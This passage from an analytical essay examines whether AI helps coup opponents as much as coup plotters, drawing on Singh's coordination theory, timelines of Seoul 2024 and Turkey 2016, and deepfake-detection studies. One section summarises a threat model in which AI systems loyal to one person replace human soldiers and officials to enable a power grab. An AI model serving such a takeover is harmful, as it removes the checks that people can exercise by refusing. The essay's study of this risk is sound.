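# Whether AI speeds up resistance to a seizure of power as much as it speeds up the seizure

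## What a seizure of power is, and what the two sides race to do

A coup d'état, or coup, is an illegal and usually sudden attempt, usually by soldiers or officials, to take control of a state. In 1973, for example, General Augusto Pinochet and Chile's army overthrew President Salvador Allende and put the military in charge. In *The Anti-Coup*, a handbook on how societies can resist coups, Sharp and Jenkins write that the plotters usually occupy the centres of command and administration, replace the chief executive and top officials, and then extend their control to the rest of the state. They say successful coups take 48 hours at most.

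In a self-coup, a leader already in office unlawfully seizes extra power. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, did this in July 2021 by dismissing parliament and the judiciary. The political scientists John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, who maintain a dataset of coups, wrote in Asia Times in December 2024 that they had recorded 46 self-coup attempts by elected leaders since 1945, about a third of them in the previous ten years. More than four in five of these attempts succeeded, compared with half of ordinary coup attempts. *Power Grabs from the Top* (Goldsmith, 2024) counts 147 self-coups by national leaders of all kinds between 1950 and 2022.

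Scholars disagree about how slow a self-coup can be. Goldsmith uses the word only for rapid grabs, not incremental takeovers. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the Forethought institute who studies how AI could help people seize power, uses the looser term "executive coup". In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, he gives Venezuela as the best example, where leaders took apart the checks on their power over many years. A race needs a starting point, so the idea of two sides racing fits Venezuela badly. Unlike Saied's takeover in Tunisia, Venezuela's did not begin on a day that people could name.

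After a sudden seizure of power, the consolidators are the people who seized it and are trying to secure their control. The opponents are the citizens, officials, parties and soldiers who try to reverse the seizure. Counter-mobilization is the opponents' organized public and institutional action, such as strikes, marches, votes in parliament and refusals to obey. The consolidation period runs from the first move until reversal becomes very unlikely.

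There is such a period because holding a ministry building is of little use without the staff who run the ministry. In 1920 the leaders of the Kapp Putsch, a right-wing coup against Germany's young republic, held the capital, Berlin, but the banks refused them money. According to *Civil Resistance Against Coups* (Zunes, 2017), they could not even find secretaries to type their memos.

### Why officers back the side they expect to win

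*Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, is the most influential recent account of why some coups succeed and others fail. It draws on 300 hours of interviews with coup participants and a dataset of 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Singh treats a coup as a coordination game, a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing", as quoted from the book in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*. He rejects two older views, that a coup is a small battle, which the stronger or more skilful side wins, and that it is a kind of violent election among the powerful, which the more popular side wins.

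Officers have reason to do what other officers are doing, because they do not want to end up on the losing side and they dread dragging the country into a civil war. In the Democracy Paradox interview *Naunihal Singh on the Myth of the Coup Contagion* (2022), Singh described officers who preferred one side but backed the other because it seemed to be winning and they put stability above their own politics.

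Singh uses a game called the battle of the sexes, in which two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different outings, and each would rather go to the other's choice together than to their own alone. To take an invented example, an officer who likes the government might put a value of 2 on siding with the government along with the rest of the army, 1 on siding with the plotters along with the rest of the army, and 0 on standing against everyone else. If the officer thinks the others will join the plotters with probability *p*, joining the coup is worth *p* × 1 and staying loyal is worth (1 − *p*) × 2, so joining is better once *p* is above two thirds. For an officer who likes the plotters, the 2 and the 1 are swapped and the threshold is one third. Political sympathies therefore affect the decision when *p* is between the two thresholds, but both officers join when it is above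 two thirds and neither joins when it is below one third.

A small part of an army can therefore win by raising the other commanders' estimates of *p*, even if the brigades, weapons and politics stay the same. Suppose one of an army's ten brigades rebels, and the commanders of the other nine all prefer the government to the degree just described. If the plotters persuade all nine that *p* is 0.7, all nine join and the coup has the whole army by evening. If the nine put *p* at 0.6, they stay loyal and the rebels are outnumbered nine to one.

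The plotters are protected because the nine commanders cannot easily confirm one another's loyalty. If they had common knowledge of it (each knows that the others are loyal, knows that the others know it, and so on), the coup would be hopeless. But meeting to establish this is dangerous, because if the coup succeeds, anyone who attended will have opposed the new rulers. Davidson makes the same point with a tenth of an army against the rest. The coup can succeed without the majority joining it, as long as they do nothing.

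Much of what plotters do in the first hours makes sense as an attempt to influence *p*. Sutton (2016), reviewing Singh's *Seizing Power*, highlights Singh's phrase for this, "making a fact": the plotters bluff senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. The classic means is a broadcast. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers Handbook* that plotters should take the main television and radio stations, shut down the ones they are not using, and announce that they have already succeeded. This helps them much more than a speech about the justice of their cause. It also helps if a general makes the announcement in person, because viewers reason that nobody would show their face without expecting to win. Parliament buildings have no tactical value, but troops standing in front of one suggest that somebody new is in charge. Davidson describes a quieter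 method from Singh's book, in which the plotters gather the top commanders, tell them that everyone present has already agreed, and wait for an objection. If nobody objects, each commander has seen all the others accept the coup.

A seizure of power depends a good deal on people staying silent, so early and public resistance can do it great damage. On the night of Spain's attempted coup in 1981, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in military uniform and opposed it, and Singh credits that broadcast with defeating the coup. In the Soviet Union in August 1991, hardline officials detained President Mikhail Gorbachev and had far more force than Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, who led the resistance. Orbach (2017), in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*, summarizes Singh's explanation that they lost anyway because Yeltsin's side convinced the army and the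 public that the plotters were feeble old men whose soldiers were deserting them. This was partly bluff and partly true. Sharp and Jenkins record that the commanders of the paratroops, the air force and an elite KGB unit all refused to storm the Russian parliament. Such defection, meaning refusal by soldiers, police or officials to carry out the consolidators' orders, results from doubt about who will win and also adds to that doubt.

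Protests can have the same effect as a king appearing on television. *Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* presents a formal model in which protest combines what many citizens privately know into a signal that every member of the elite can see. Because each member knows that the others have seen it too, they react more strongly than the information alone would justify. The model covers protest that helps elites coordinate a coup against a leader. After a seizure, the consolidators are the leaders, so the same logic should work against them.

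Singh himself, as Orbach reports, concludes that civilians hardly matter during a coup unless they have influence over officers, and that street demonstrations are unlikely to stop a coup that is otherwise succeeding. Zunes objects that this leaves out how the population shapes the choices of the elite. There are too few cases to settle the disagreement statistically. Aslan and Özkan searched the existing datasets of military coups and found only 19 in which civilians resisted at all. Singh's theory, however, is compatible with a larger role for civilians. If officers act on what they expect other officers to do, anything they can all see may change the outcome, including a large crowd in a public square.

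Other objections concern the theory itself. Sutton notes that its statistical support consists of two correlations, one between a coup's success and the plotters' rank and the other between its success and the results of earlier coups, and that senior officers may win simply because they command more troops. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, cites a 1967 coup attempt in Ghana that failed even though the plotters controlled the message, because loyal mid-level officers arrested them. Orbach adds a 1936 rising by junior officers in Japan, which was doomed once the emperor, whom the rebels themselves considered divine, ordered the army to put it down.

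In Turkey in July 2016, the plotters took over a major television station and announced their victory, as the theory recommends, but they lost. Singh blames the delivery, because a newsreader read out an anonymous statement and President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan got on the air through a channel that the plotters had failed to shut down. Orbach thinks no single broadcast can make a coup's success look settled in a country with so many television, radio and internet channels. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) stress that Erdoğan called out a mass following, which no civilian government in modern Turkey had managed before. They also stress that mid-level officers led the attempt, and that nobody can know how it would have gone under top generals. One case is not enough to tell which of them is right. In all of these explanations, the plotters never made success look settled, which is the part of Singh's account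 that matters most for a race.

### The two clocks

After their first move, the consolidators need time to make their control look settled, so that officers, officials and the public expect everyone else to accept it. Sharp and Jenkins call this a "crucial period" and argue that consolidating control takes time and effort even when nobody resists. Opponents need to show publicly, before the period ends, that control is not settled. They don't need to have won by then, and a vote, a rival broadcast or a crowd that soldiers decline to disperse may be enough.

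In South Korea, for example, the National Assembly voted to repeal martial law about two and a half hours after it was declared. According to *Making Sense of South Korea’s Senseless Martial Law Declaration*, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared it at roughly 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024. Just after 1 a.m., all 190 members present, including 18 from Yoon's own party, voted for repeal. At about 4:30 a.m., Yoon announced that he was withdrawing the order.

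The opponents usually start at a disadvantage because the plotters have had time to prepare. Zunes observes that plotters are most vulnerable in the first hours and days, before they have a firm hold on the security forces, but that their opponents must act in that time without the organization, trained people and communications that a longer campaign would have built up. Each side can also slow the other down. A crowd around a parliament delays the plotters, and an internet shutdown (a deliberate cut or severe restriction of internet or mobile service by an authority) delays their opponents.

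AI changes how quickly each side can do its tasks. The speed gain on a task is the time it takes without AI divided by the time it takes with AI. If volunteers need six hours to translate an appeal into several languages, and a language model with one person checking its work needs ten minutes, the speed gain is 36.

A gain of that size on one task can speed up the whole effort very little. Suppose opponents need 72 hours in all, the steps must happen one after another, and translation takes six of those hours. Cutting translation to ten minutes brings the total to a little over 66 hours, which makes the whole effort about 1.09 times as fast. People still have to hear the appeal, believe it, decide to act and travel.

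The outcome of the race depends on the ratio of the two sides' overall speed gains. Suppose that without AI, consolidators need *C* hours and opponents need *R* hours, and that AI divides these times by *c* and *r*. Opponents finish first if *R*/*r* is smaller than *C*/*c*, which is the same as *r*/*c* being larger than *R*/*C*. If *C* is 48 and *R* is 72, the opponents' speed gain has to be more than one and a half times the consolidators'. If AI makes both sides three times as fast, the consolidators finish in 16 hours and the opponents in 24, which is still too late. If it makes the opponents four times as fast and the consolidators only twice as fast, the opponents finish first, in 18 hours against 24.

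### Two claims about who gains more

Many who write about AI and coups expect the consolidators to gain more than their opponents. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is the fullest statement of this view. Rulers have always depended on other people, who can refuse to cooperate, and the Kapp Putsch collapsed when enough of them did. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that AI systems loyal to one person could take over the work of soldiers, officials and strikers, so that a refusal would no longer do the rulers much harm. The same systems would help them watch the population, censor it and identify political opponents. A small group with exclusive access to the strongest systems could also plan, persuade and hack at a level nobody else could match. The argument concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in these fields. On this view, AI shortens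 the time the consolidators need and also removes some of the means by which opponents could delay them.

AI may help the opponents of a takeover because most of their work in the first hours involves information. They must find out whether the news is true, tell others, agree on a place and a time, translate their appeals into the languages that citizens and soldiers speak, and record abuses before the evidence disappears. In 1991 Russian television technicians copied their banned news programmes onto videotape and sent the tapes to twenty cities, while organizers pasted leaflets around the Moscow metro. Software can now do much of this kind of work in minutes for people with no staff or budget, and opponents have more time to save because they usually start unprepared. They may also need less from AI than the consolidators do, if Orbach is right that it is hard to make a takeover falsely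 appear settled in a country with many channels. Davidson states that the consolidators have an advantage only if they can deny their opponents AI of similar power. Forethought therefore recommends that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent parties.

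## Stopping a seizure in its first hours: what past cases required

How much opponents could gain from faster information depends on how much of their time they spend handling it. Journalists, courts and scholars have reconstructed the timing of the steps on two nights, those of the declaration of martial law in South Korea in December 2024 and the attempted coup in Turkey in July 2016.

### Seoul, 3–4 December 2024

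South Korea's president can declare martial law, but a majority of the 300-member National Assembly can vote to end it. When Yoon Suk Yeol declared it, his opponents therefore had an unusually clear task, which was to get at least 151 lawmakers into one room and keep soldiers out until the vote was over.

The sources disagree about when Yoon declared martial law. Reuters' *South Korea's short-lived martial law* (2024) puts the declaration at 10:23 p.m., and an Associated Press timeline carried by Central Maine (2024) puts it at 10:29. Most likely, the televised address began at 10:23 and Yoon reached the declaration a few minutes later. The BBC's *Fear, fury and triumph* puts his speech at 11 p.m., when the decree took effect.

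By 10:40 the main opposition Democratic Party had called for an emergency session, according to the Korea Herald's timeline, *What unfolded on Tuesday night in Seoul* (2024). The party's leader, Lee Jae-myung, urged all lawmakers to go to the Assembly, and the leader of Yoon's own party joined the call for annulment. Asia Business Daily reported that night that the Democratic Party had also told aides and party members to come with their identity cards.

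Police closed the gates at 10:50, the Assembly's secretary general later told reporters (The Korea Times, 2024). After that, lawmakers who reached the Assembly also had to get past a police line. The speaker, Woo Won-shik, who was 67, climbed a fence. At about 11:15 Lee began a livestream from his car and asked citizens to come and help lawmakers get inside. It ran for nearly 23 minutes and, towards the end, showed him climbing a fence too. Another lawmaker, Hong Kee-won, had been asleep until his wife woke him. He told the BBC that police turned him away even after he showed his identification, and that protesters then lifted him over a 1.5-metre fence. The number of lawmakers present passed 150 around midnight, just over an hour and a half after the declaration.

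By then the first special forces had landed on the grounds. The secretary general counted about 230 soldiers arriving by helicopter from 11:48 p.m. and another 50 climbing the wall at 12:40 a.m. Thousands of people had gathered outside. Human Rights Watch's *In South Korea, Democracy and Human Rights Prevail* (2024) describes some of them forming a human chain to buy time for the vote. Others stood or lay in front of military vehicles. Inside, aides and staff stacked benches, tables and sofas against the entrances and sprayed soldiers with a fire extinguisher.

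Soldiers tried the doors at 12:27 and entered the main building through a broken window about ten minutes later. Woo opened the session at 12:35, according to the Associated Press, or at 12:48, according to the Korea Herald. The 190 members present voted to end martial law at 1:02 or 1:04. By then the soldiers had been in the building for about 25 minutes but had not reached the chamber.

They began to leave within minutes of the vote, but Yoon had not given up. According to Asia News Network's *Former South Korean president Yoon considered 2nd martial law declaration*, a military aide later testified that he heard Yoon tell a commander to keep trying to get in even if the motion passed, because Yoon could declare martial law two or three more times. One helicopter with reinforcements landed at 1:14 and took off again three minutes later. The cabinet formally lifted martial law between 4:30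 and 4:40. In 1952, a South Korean president had ignored a vote of this kind, according to ICONnect's *Testing Democratic Resilience*. The difference in 2024 was that soldiers, police and officials treated the vote as binding.

### Why the soldiers held back

When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it credited the quick vote to lift martial law to "the resistance of citizens and the passive performance of duties" by soldiers and police (*The April 4 Impeachment Ruling*, Korea Herald translation). The two are hard to separate, because soldiers' reluctance to hurt people slows them down only when people are in their way.

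A shortage of troops does not explain the failure. About 280 soldiers reached the Assembly, compared with 98 when the army moved on it in 1980, according to Asia Business Daily's *Comparing Martial Law and Troop Deployment to the National Assembly in 1980*. The whole force that night numbered about 1,500 and had more than 10,000 live rounds, which officers never handed out, according to Defence Ministry data in Daum's *1,500 troops, 100 military vehicles, 12 helicopters deployed*. The trial court that convicted Yoon of insurrection in February 2026 sentenced him to life imprisonment rather than death, partly because there had been efforts to limit live ammunition and direct force, and partly because the plan was not very sophisticated, as Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea* (2026) explains. Yoon's appeal was still pending in November 2026.

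Much of the evidence about the troops' restraint comes from officers who had reason to present themselves well. General Kwak Jong-geun, who led the special forces, told lawmakers three days later that he had refused to issue live ammunition and had told his men not to drag anyone out (The Washington Times, 2024). In testimony reported by Asia Business Daily, the leader of the unit inside the building described a less resolute Kwak, who called at 12:17 to ask about using tasers or blanks, and again at 12:36 to ask, in a pleading tone, whether the men could get in, because the number of lawmakers must not pass 150. Both accounts fit a report in The Korea Times (2024) that Kwak had orders from Yoon and the defence minister, and that he stopped the advance when commanders on the spot told him they could not proceed.

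The case of Colonel Cho Sung-hyun is even less settled. Cho commanded troops from the capital's garrison and told some of them to wait on the far side of Seogang Bridge, so those troops were not at the doors of the Assembly, which stands on an island across the bridge. Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, counts Cho among the night's hidden heroes, and a first special prosecutor treated the order to wait as passivity or refusal. In August 2026 a second team indicted Cho for taking part in the insurrection. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that the team did so because Cho had sent troops towards the Assembly with batons and did not promptly withdraw them after receiving the order to remove lawmakers. Courts have not yet decided which interpretation is right.

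Another officer, Colonel Kim Moon-sang, controlled access to the airspace over Seoul. He refused the helicopter crews three times, first at 10:46, when they would not clearly state their purpose. Won says this delayed them by 40 minutes, but the crews' radio transcripts suggest a shorter delay. *On the day martial law was declared* (Kang and Kim, 2026) reports an order to hold at 10:59 and clearance at 11:11, 12 minutes later. Even from Colonel Kim's first refusal to the clearance, only 25 minutes passed.

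The difference matters because the margin was thin. Acting 12 minutes sooner would have brought the soldiers to the doors at 12:15, when enough lawmakers had already arrived for a quorum, while acting 40 minutes sooner would have brought them there at 11:47, before there was one. If the longer estimate is right, one colonel's question about paperwork may have determined the outcome.

Yoon's side also did not block its opponents' communications. The army announced media controls at 11:28 but took no immediate steps to enforce them, and broadcasters showed the Assembly live all night. There had been plans to do more. The national police chief testified that Yoon had ordered him, hours before the declaration, to occupy several newsrooms, and a court found that the prime minister had discussed cutting off water and electricity to critical outlets. KSL's *South Korea's top court overturns charges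 against ex-prime minister for his role* reports that the Supreme Court left that finding standing in November 2026. Lee's livestream therefore worked under conditions that a better-prepared plotter would not have allowed. Myanmar's army, for example, cut communications on the first morning of its 2021 coup.

### Turkey, 15–16 July 2016

In Turkey the government itself opposed the coup, and it had far more resources than a parliamentary opposition. Erdoğan's party, the AKP, had about 10 million members, of whom 1.6 million held activist roles down to the local precinct. Esen and Gumuscu describe weekly neighbourhood meetings and a central messaging system that the party had been building since 2001.

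At about 10 p.m. fighter jets flew over Ankara, the capital, and tanks stopped traffic on Istanbul's bridges. In Mamak, a district of Ankara with an army base, party organizers met within 15 minutes of the first news. Within half an hour they had reached 105,000 members by text message and social media. Thousands of people stood in front of the base's gate and kept the tanks from leaving. At about 11 p.m. the prime minister went on live television and called the operation an insurrection.

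Erdoğan himself first appeared just after midnight, when a presenter on CNN Türk held up a phone showing him on a FaceTime call. He told people to go to the squares and to take back Istanbul's main airport. Demirdis, Vicari and Reilly (2023), in *Hashtag publics, networked framing and the July 2016 'coup' in Turkey*, write that most citizens learned of the coup from this call. That is hard to reconcile with the prime minister's broadcast an hour earlier, or with the AKP members who were already gathering at local party offices when Erdoğan spoke. In a survey in Istanbul on 26 July, 57 per cent of those who had gone out before the call were AKP members and 83 per cent had voted for the party. Of those who went out afterwards, 90 per cent had voted for it. The call brought more people into the streets but apparently did not widen the range of their political views.

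Mosques and Twitter spread the appeal further. Officials of the state's religious directorate told the imams of more than 86,000 mosques to recite the salah, a prayer normally used to announce funerals, over their loudspeakers, which could reach people who were asleep or had no phone. Many imams added a call to defend the country. Twitter traffic in Turkey rose to 35 times its usual volume, and between midnight and 4 a.m. users posted half a million messages with hashtags against the coup. Some shared times and places for protests or showed where soldiers were. But Demirdis and colleagues analysed a quarter of a million posts under one of these hashtags and concluded that it served mainly as government propaganda. Erdoğan's supporters were dominant, and 72 per cent of the posts were retweets or modified tweets.

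Local governments loyal to the party parked 6,000 trucks and earthmovers in Istanbul alone, blocking roads, helipads and the approaches to communications centres. Soldiers killed two of the drivers that night. Sending the order for such a blockade takes seconds, but carrying it out requires someone who owns the trucks and drivers who are willing to leave home and park in front of a tank.

The coup was also weak in ways that had little to do with its opponents' speed. The chief of the general staff and the other top commanders refused to support it. The plotters seem not to have approached the opposition parties beforehand. They raided Erdoğan's hotel on the coast after he had left, and reached CNN Türk's studios only after he had spoken. By early morning it was clear that most of the armed forces were not with them. Esen and Gumuscu still think the crowds mattered, because they discouraged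 cautious officers from joining the coup. On the government's side, 173 civilians, 62 police officers and five soldiers died. Some troops had laid down their arms rather than fire on civilians, but others shot civilians or drove over them.

After the coup attempt failed, the Turkish government arrested thousands of officers. Zunes counts Turkey as a case in which a civilian government used successful popular resistance to consolidate its own authoritarian rule. The tools that had stopped the coup did not prevent this.

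Four days after the coup attempt, the political scientist Joshua Tucker proposed a general reason why such tools might favour a coup's opponents. In *Tweeting Turkey, or how social media may have fundamentally changed the future* (2016), he assumes, like Singh, that most of a coup's potential supporters wait for signs of success before they join. Plotters therefore need a quiet interval after their first move to win them over, and live video from the streets may take that interval away. Tucker expected fewer coup attempts, expected more of them to fail, and expected those that succeeded to need more committed participants from the start. He also warned that the next plotters might bring their own social media team. Soldiers have since taken power in Mali in 2020 and Sudan in 2021, which shows that phones and live video are not enough to stop a coup. These cases do not refute Tucker's prediction,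 because it concerned rates and he tied it to how many people use social media.

### Resistance without digital tools, and resistance that failed

Opponents of the August 1991 coup in Moscow communicated through leaflets, copied videotapes and word of mouth. The plotters announced on the morning of 19 August that they had taken over, and by 21 August they had given up. In between, demonstrators surrounded the Russian parliament, and Yeltsin, whom the plotters had failed to arrest, directed the resistance from inside. A tape sent to another city by train or plane took hours to arrive, which was fast enough against plotters who hesitated for three days but would have been far too slow on a night like the one in Seoul. If the elite units had obeyed the order to storm the building, the opponents would have needed a way to move much faster or to survive losing it.

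The Kapp Putsch of 1920, Zunes's earliest example, ended before Germany had radio broadcasting. The ousted government fled Berlin and called a general strike. The trade unions and the main parties of the centre and left joined the call the same day, and up to 12 million people stopped work. Berlin lost gas, water and electricity. Almost all of the army had supported the putsch or stayed neutral, and the strike defeated it without soldiers changing sides. The unions already had members, local officers and a habit of striking together, much as the AKP had precinct workers in Turkey.

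Well-organized resistance can still fail. Zunes calls the campaigns against the coups in Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012 impressive, but the new rulers crushed both. Opponents in both countries had time to learn what had happened and to organize. They lost because those in power outlasted them, and faster messages do little to prevent that.

Zunes also argues from his cases that resistance should defend society rather than a particular place, and the German strike of 1920 supports this. In Seoul, however, people were right to rush to defend the National Assembly, because lawmakers voting in its chamber could legally require Yoon to lift martial law. A strike might eventually have defeated him, but it would have taken days, giving soldiers time to arrest the 14 people the defence minister had told military intelligence to locate.

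### What comparisons between coups can show

*When do civilians resist military coup attempts?* (Aslan and Özkan, 2023) is the broadest search for such cases. It identifies 19 coups that civilians resisted and compares eight of them in detail. Four conditions recurred: a shared desire for change, a leader who had transformed the country, resistance by the leadership itself, and strong mobilizing power in the capital and largest cities. After also examining six coups that civilians did not resist, the paper concludes that the first two conditions may create favorable conditions for resistance, but that mobilizing power and a leader who resists have more influence on whether people act.

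Both conditions were present in Seoul and in Turkey. Lee and Erdoğan each told people to come out, and each had a party that could bring them. The finding suggests a tool that helps a willing leader reach an existing network will do more to produce resistance than one meant to create a network overnight. The finding doesn't address whether the resistance succeeds.

In *Clouds with silver linings* (2023), Marianne Dahl and Kristian Skrede Gleditsch studied what happens after coups, using a global dataset with the exact dates of coups, protests and changes to political institutions. Coups made change more likely, both towards democracy and towards autocracy. Change towards democracy became more likely where there was large-scale popular mobilization, and the effect of mobilization almost doubled when there was also a coup. Without mobilization, successful coups tended to lead to more autocratic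 rule. Many of the coups studied were against dictators, so the result does not measure how often crowds restore an elected government.

According to the same article, fewer than 70 per cent of coup leaders are still in power the following year, and fewer than half after two years. Many lose power to another faction rather than to democrats, but a leader who survives the first 48 hours is evidently not safe. Opponents who miss their chance on the first night may get others later, though under worse conditions.

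None of this establishes how much resistance changes the outcome, because people are more likely to resist when a coup already looks weak. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 coups are weak and 50 are strong, and that weak ones fail 80 per cent of the time and strong ones 20 per cent, whatever civilians do. If people resist 40 of the weak coups and 10 of the strong ones, then 34 of the 50 resisted coups fail (68 per cent), compared with 16 of the 50 unresisted ones (32 per cent). The resisted coups fail more than twice as often, even though resistance has no effect in this example.

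The bias can also run the other way, because plotters who expect a general strike may never try, and a deterred coup is not counted. Some very weak coups collapse before anyone has time to march. Dahl and Gleditsch point out that coups and mobilization often have the same causes, and that protest itself makes coups more likely. Their exact dates help to establish which came first, but cannot rule out that something else caused both. Zunes chose his twelve case studies to illustrate six scenarios, and only one of these, with two cases, covers resistance that failed to defeat a coup. His cases can show how resistance succeeds, but they cannot be used to estimate how often it does.

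The timings from single nights are therefore more useful here than any success rate, even though the opponents won in both Seoul and Turkey.

### How long the steps took

Spreading the news was among the fastest steps in both countries. In Seoul, the Democratic Party called for a session within 17 minutes of the start of Yoon's address. If software had sent that call at once and every later step had come 17 minutes earlier, the vote would have taken place 144 minutes after the address began instead of 161, or about 1.12 times as fast. Those 17 minutes could still have mattered a great deal, because soldiers were inside the building for the last 25 minutes before the vote.

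Unless the table gives another starting point, times are counted from Yoon's address in Seoul and from the first military movements in Turkey, at about 10 p.m. Where sources disagree, the table gives a range. Most steps had more than one limit, so the last column is a judgement about which mattered most.

| Step | Seoul, 2024 | Turkey, 2016 | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party alerts its own people | 11–17 minutes | In Mamak, 105,000 members within 30 minutes of the first news | Information |
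| A national leader appeals to the public | About 50 minutes (Lee's livestream) | About 1 hour (prime minister); just over 2 hours (Erdoğan) | Information, and in Turkey access to a broadcaster |
| The first crowds gather | About 35 minutes | Before Erdoğan's appeal, so within about 2 hours | Travel and courage |
| Enough lawmakers arrive to hold a vote | About 95 minutes | No equivalent | Travel, and police obedience to the order to close the gates |
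| People block the troops | About 35 minutes, from the first attempt on the doors to the vote | Through the night, with crowds and parked trucks | Courage, and soldiers' reluctance to use force |
| Parliament opens its session and votes | 16–27 minutes | No equivalent | Parliamentary procedure |
| Forces stop obeying or withdraw | Minutes after the vote; about 3½ hours more until martial law formally ended | By early morning, with hundreds surrendering | Obedience |

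## Checking that a takeover and a call to resist are real

People won't act on a party's alert about a takeover unless they believe it. They have to judge whether anybody is really seizing power and whether the call to resist comes from the person whose name is on it. AI has made both harder to judge, because almost anyone can now produce a deepfake (a synthetic recording of a real person) of a president or an opposition leader.

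### Seoul, Libreville and Kyiv

When Lee Jae-myung's wife showed him a YouTube video of Yoon declaring martial law, he told her it had to be a deepfake and still thought so as he watched it, Watson, Wright and colleagues report in *South Korean opposition leader thought martial law announcement was ‘a deepfake’*. The governor of South Korea's central bank also thought the video was a deepfake and assumed that someone had hacked the broadcaster, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Lee Chang-yong, BOK Governor*. A journalist writing for the Foreign Correspondents' Club of Japan received the words "MARTIAL LAW DECLARED" on a messaging app at about 10:30 p.m., wondered whether a friend was recommending a film, and found nothing on the news sites before alerts began to arrive.

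These people doubted news that was true, which was reasonable after four decades without martial law. Their doubt delayed them by only minutes, because Yoon was on national television and nobody was broadcasting a different version.

In Gabon the doubt lasted much longer. President Ali Bongo had a stroke in the autumn of 2018 and stayed abroad, out of public view. When the government released a video of his New Year's address, critics pointed to his stiff face and how rarely he blinked, about 13 times in two minutes, and one opposition politician called it a deepfake. In Mother Jones' *The Bizarre and Terrifying Case of the “Deepfake” Video* (2019), the forensics researcher Hany Farid thought something looked wrong and the detection firm Deeptrace Labs thought the video was not a deepfake, but neither would give a definite verdict.

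A week after the video's release, officers took over Gabon's state radio. Their leader announced that the address had "reinforced doubts" about Bongo's ability to govern, according to the Oman Observer's *Gabon thwarts military coup during president’s absence* (2019). His complaint was about the president's health, and he did not allege a forgery. The authorities arrested four of the five officers within hours. MIT's *Deepfakes have shaken governments abroad* notes that forensic analysis has not shown the video to be fake, and attributes Bongo's appearance to poor health, makeup and cosmetic surgery. The video was probably real, but unlike King Juan Carlos's broadcast in Spain, it did not convince people that the man on the screen was in charge.

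Believing a false message can be worse than doubting a true one. On 16 March 2022, three weeks into Russia's full-scale invasion, hackers put a message on a Ukrainian network's news ticker telling Ukrainians to stop fighting, and posted a deepfake of President Volodymyr Zelensky saying much the same on hacked Ukrainian websites. According to DFRLab's *Russian War Report* (2022), Zelensky replied with a short video calling the messages a childish provocation. The Quint's *Deepfake Video of President Zelenskyy Shared to Claim He Was Surrendering* reports that the government had warned on 2 March that such a fake might come. John Scott-Railton, a researcher at the Citizen Lab, told Fortune (2022) that the fake was unconvincing and that Zelensky could reply fast. Opponents of a coup can no longer count on fakes being unconvincing, and plotters can prevent a fast reply by detaining the leader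 or cutting off the leader's communications.

People have since faked coups and defections. In December 2025 an AI-generated video reported that an officer had taken power in France. heise online's *Fake news about coup* reports that the video had been played twelve million times on Facebook by the time a worried African head of state wrote to President Emmanuel Macron about it. Facebook refused Macron's request to remove it, even after he called the company himself, LBC reported. In July 2026, during student protests in New Delhi, an AI-generated video showed India's most senior officer saying that more than 30,000 soldiers had resigned in sympathy. The government denied this, according to IANS's *Jantar Mantar protests* (2026). If Singh is right that officers do what they expect other officers to do, a video faking defections could be more dangerous in a real coup than one faking the president.

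### How well people and software spot fakes

Looking and listening closely does not help much. *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest of the recent experiments, in which 1,768 people played an online game where they heard clips and judged whether each was real. The clips included fakes from 138 voice-synthesis systems. Players correctly identified 71.2 per cent of the fakes, almost the same as in a similar study in 2021, but accuracy on genuine speech had fallen from 72.7 per cent to 64.1. This increased suspicion of real speech makes it harder to rouse people with a genuine recording. The players chose to take part, so they may not represent the public, and nobody told them that their safety depended on the answer.

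*Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* found that adding video raised people's accuracy slightly, from 68 per cent with audio alone to 75 per cent. In *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), participants recognized 79 per cent of real videos and 72 per cent of deepfakes, and were equally confident about both. In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, by Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), 110 people judged two sets of clips with 63.3 and 59.5 per cent accuracy at first viewing, and overestimated their performance by about 12 percentage points. Those clips came from older collections, so current fakes might well have fooled more people.

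The task in *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) was closest to the one people face during a coup, since participants had to decide whether the speaker was the person named. They were right 81 per cent of the time overall and 73 per cent on fakes, but the study had only 24 participants.

Software does better under good conditions. Müller and Choong's detector was right 94.5 per cent of the time, though only about 84 per cent on voices from one common family of models. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.) *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study by Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026), estimates that the company's image and video detectors are right about 95 per cent of the time when they know the generator and nobody has tried to fool them. In a coup somebody will try to fool them, and the study cites research in which deliberate attacks cut the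 share of deepfakes that some detectors caught to below 70 per cent, and in some cases below 30. It also points out that people will trust the best detectors most, so those detectors' failures will do the most harm.

A frightened citizen is more likely to ask a chatbot than to run a forensic tool. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked chatbots to judge AI-generated videos. In 2.5 per cent of tests, ChatGPT disclosed that it could not reliably detect such videos. Gemini did so in 10 per cent and Grok in 13 per cent.

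### What a second and a third source add

Suppose a video of an opposition leader calling people into the streets is equally likely to be real or fake. A viewer who is right 60 per cent of the time, about as often as Hashmi and colleagues' participants, judges it real. That judgement is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if the video is real as if it is fake, so the odds that it is real rise from even to 1.5 to 1, a probability of 60 per cent.

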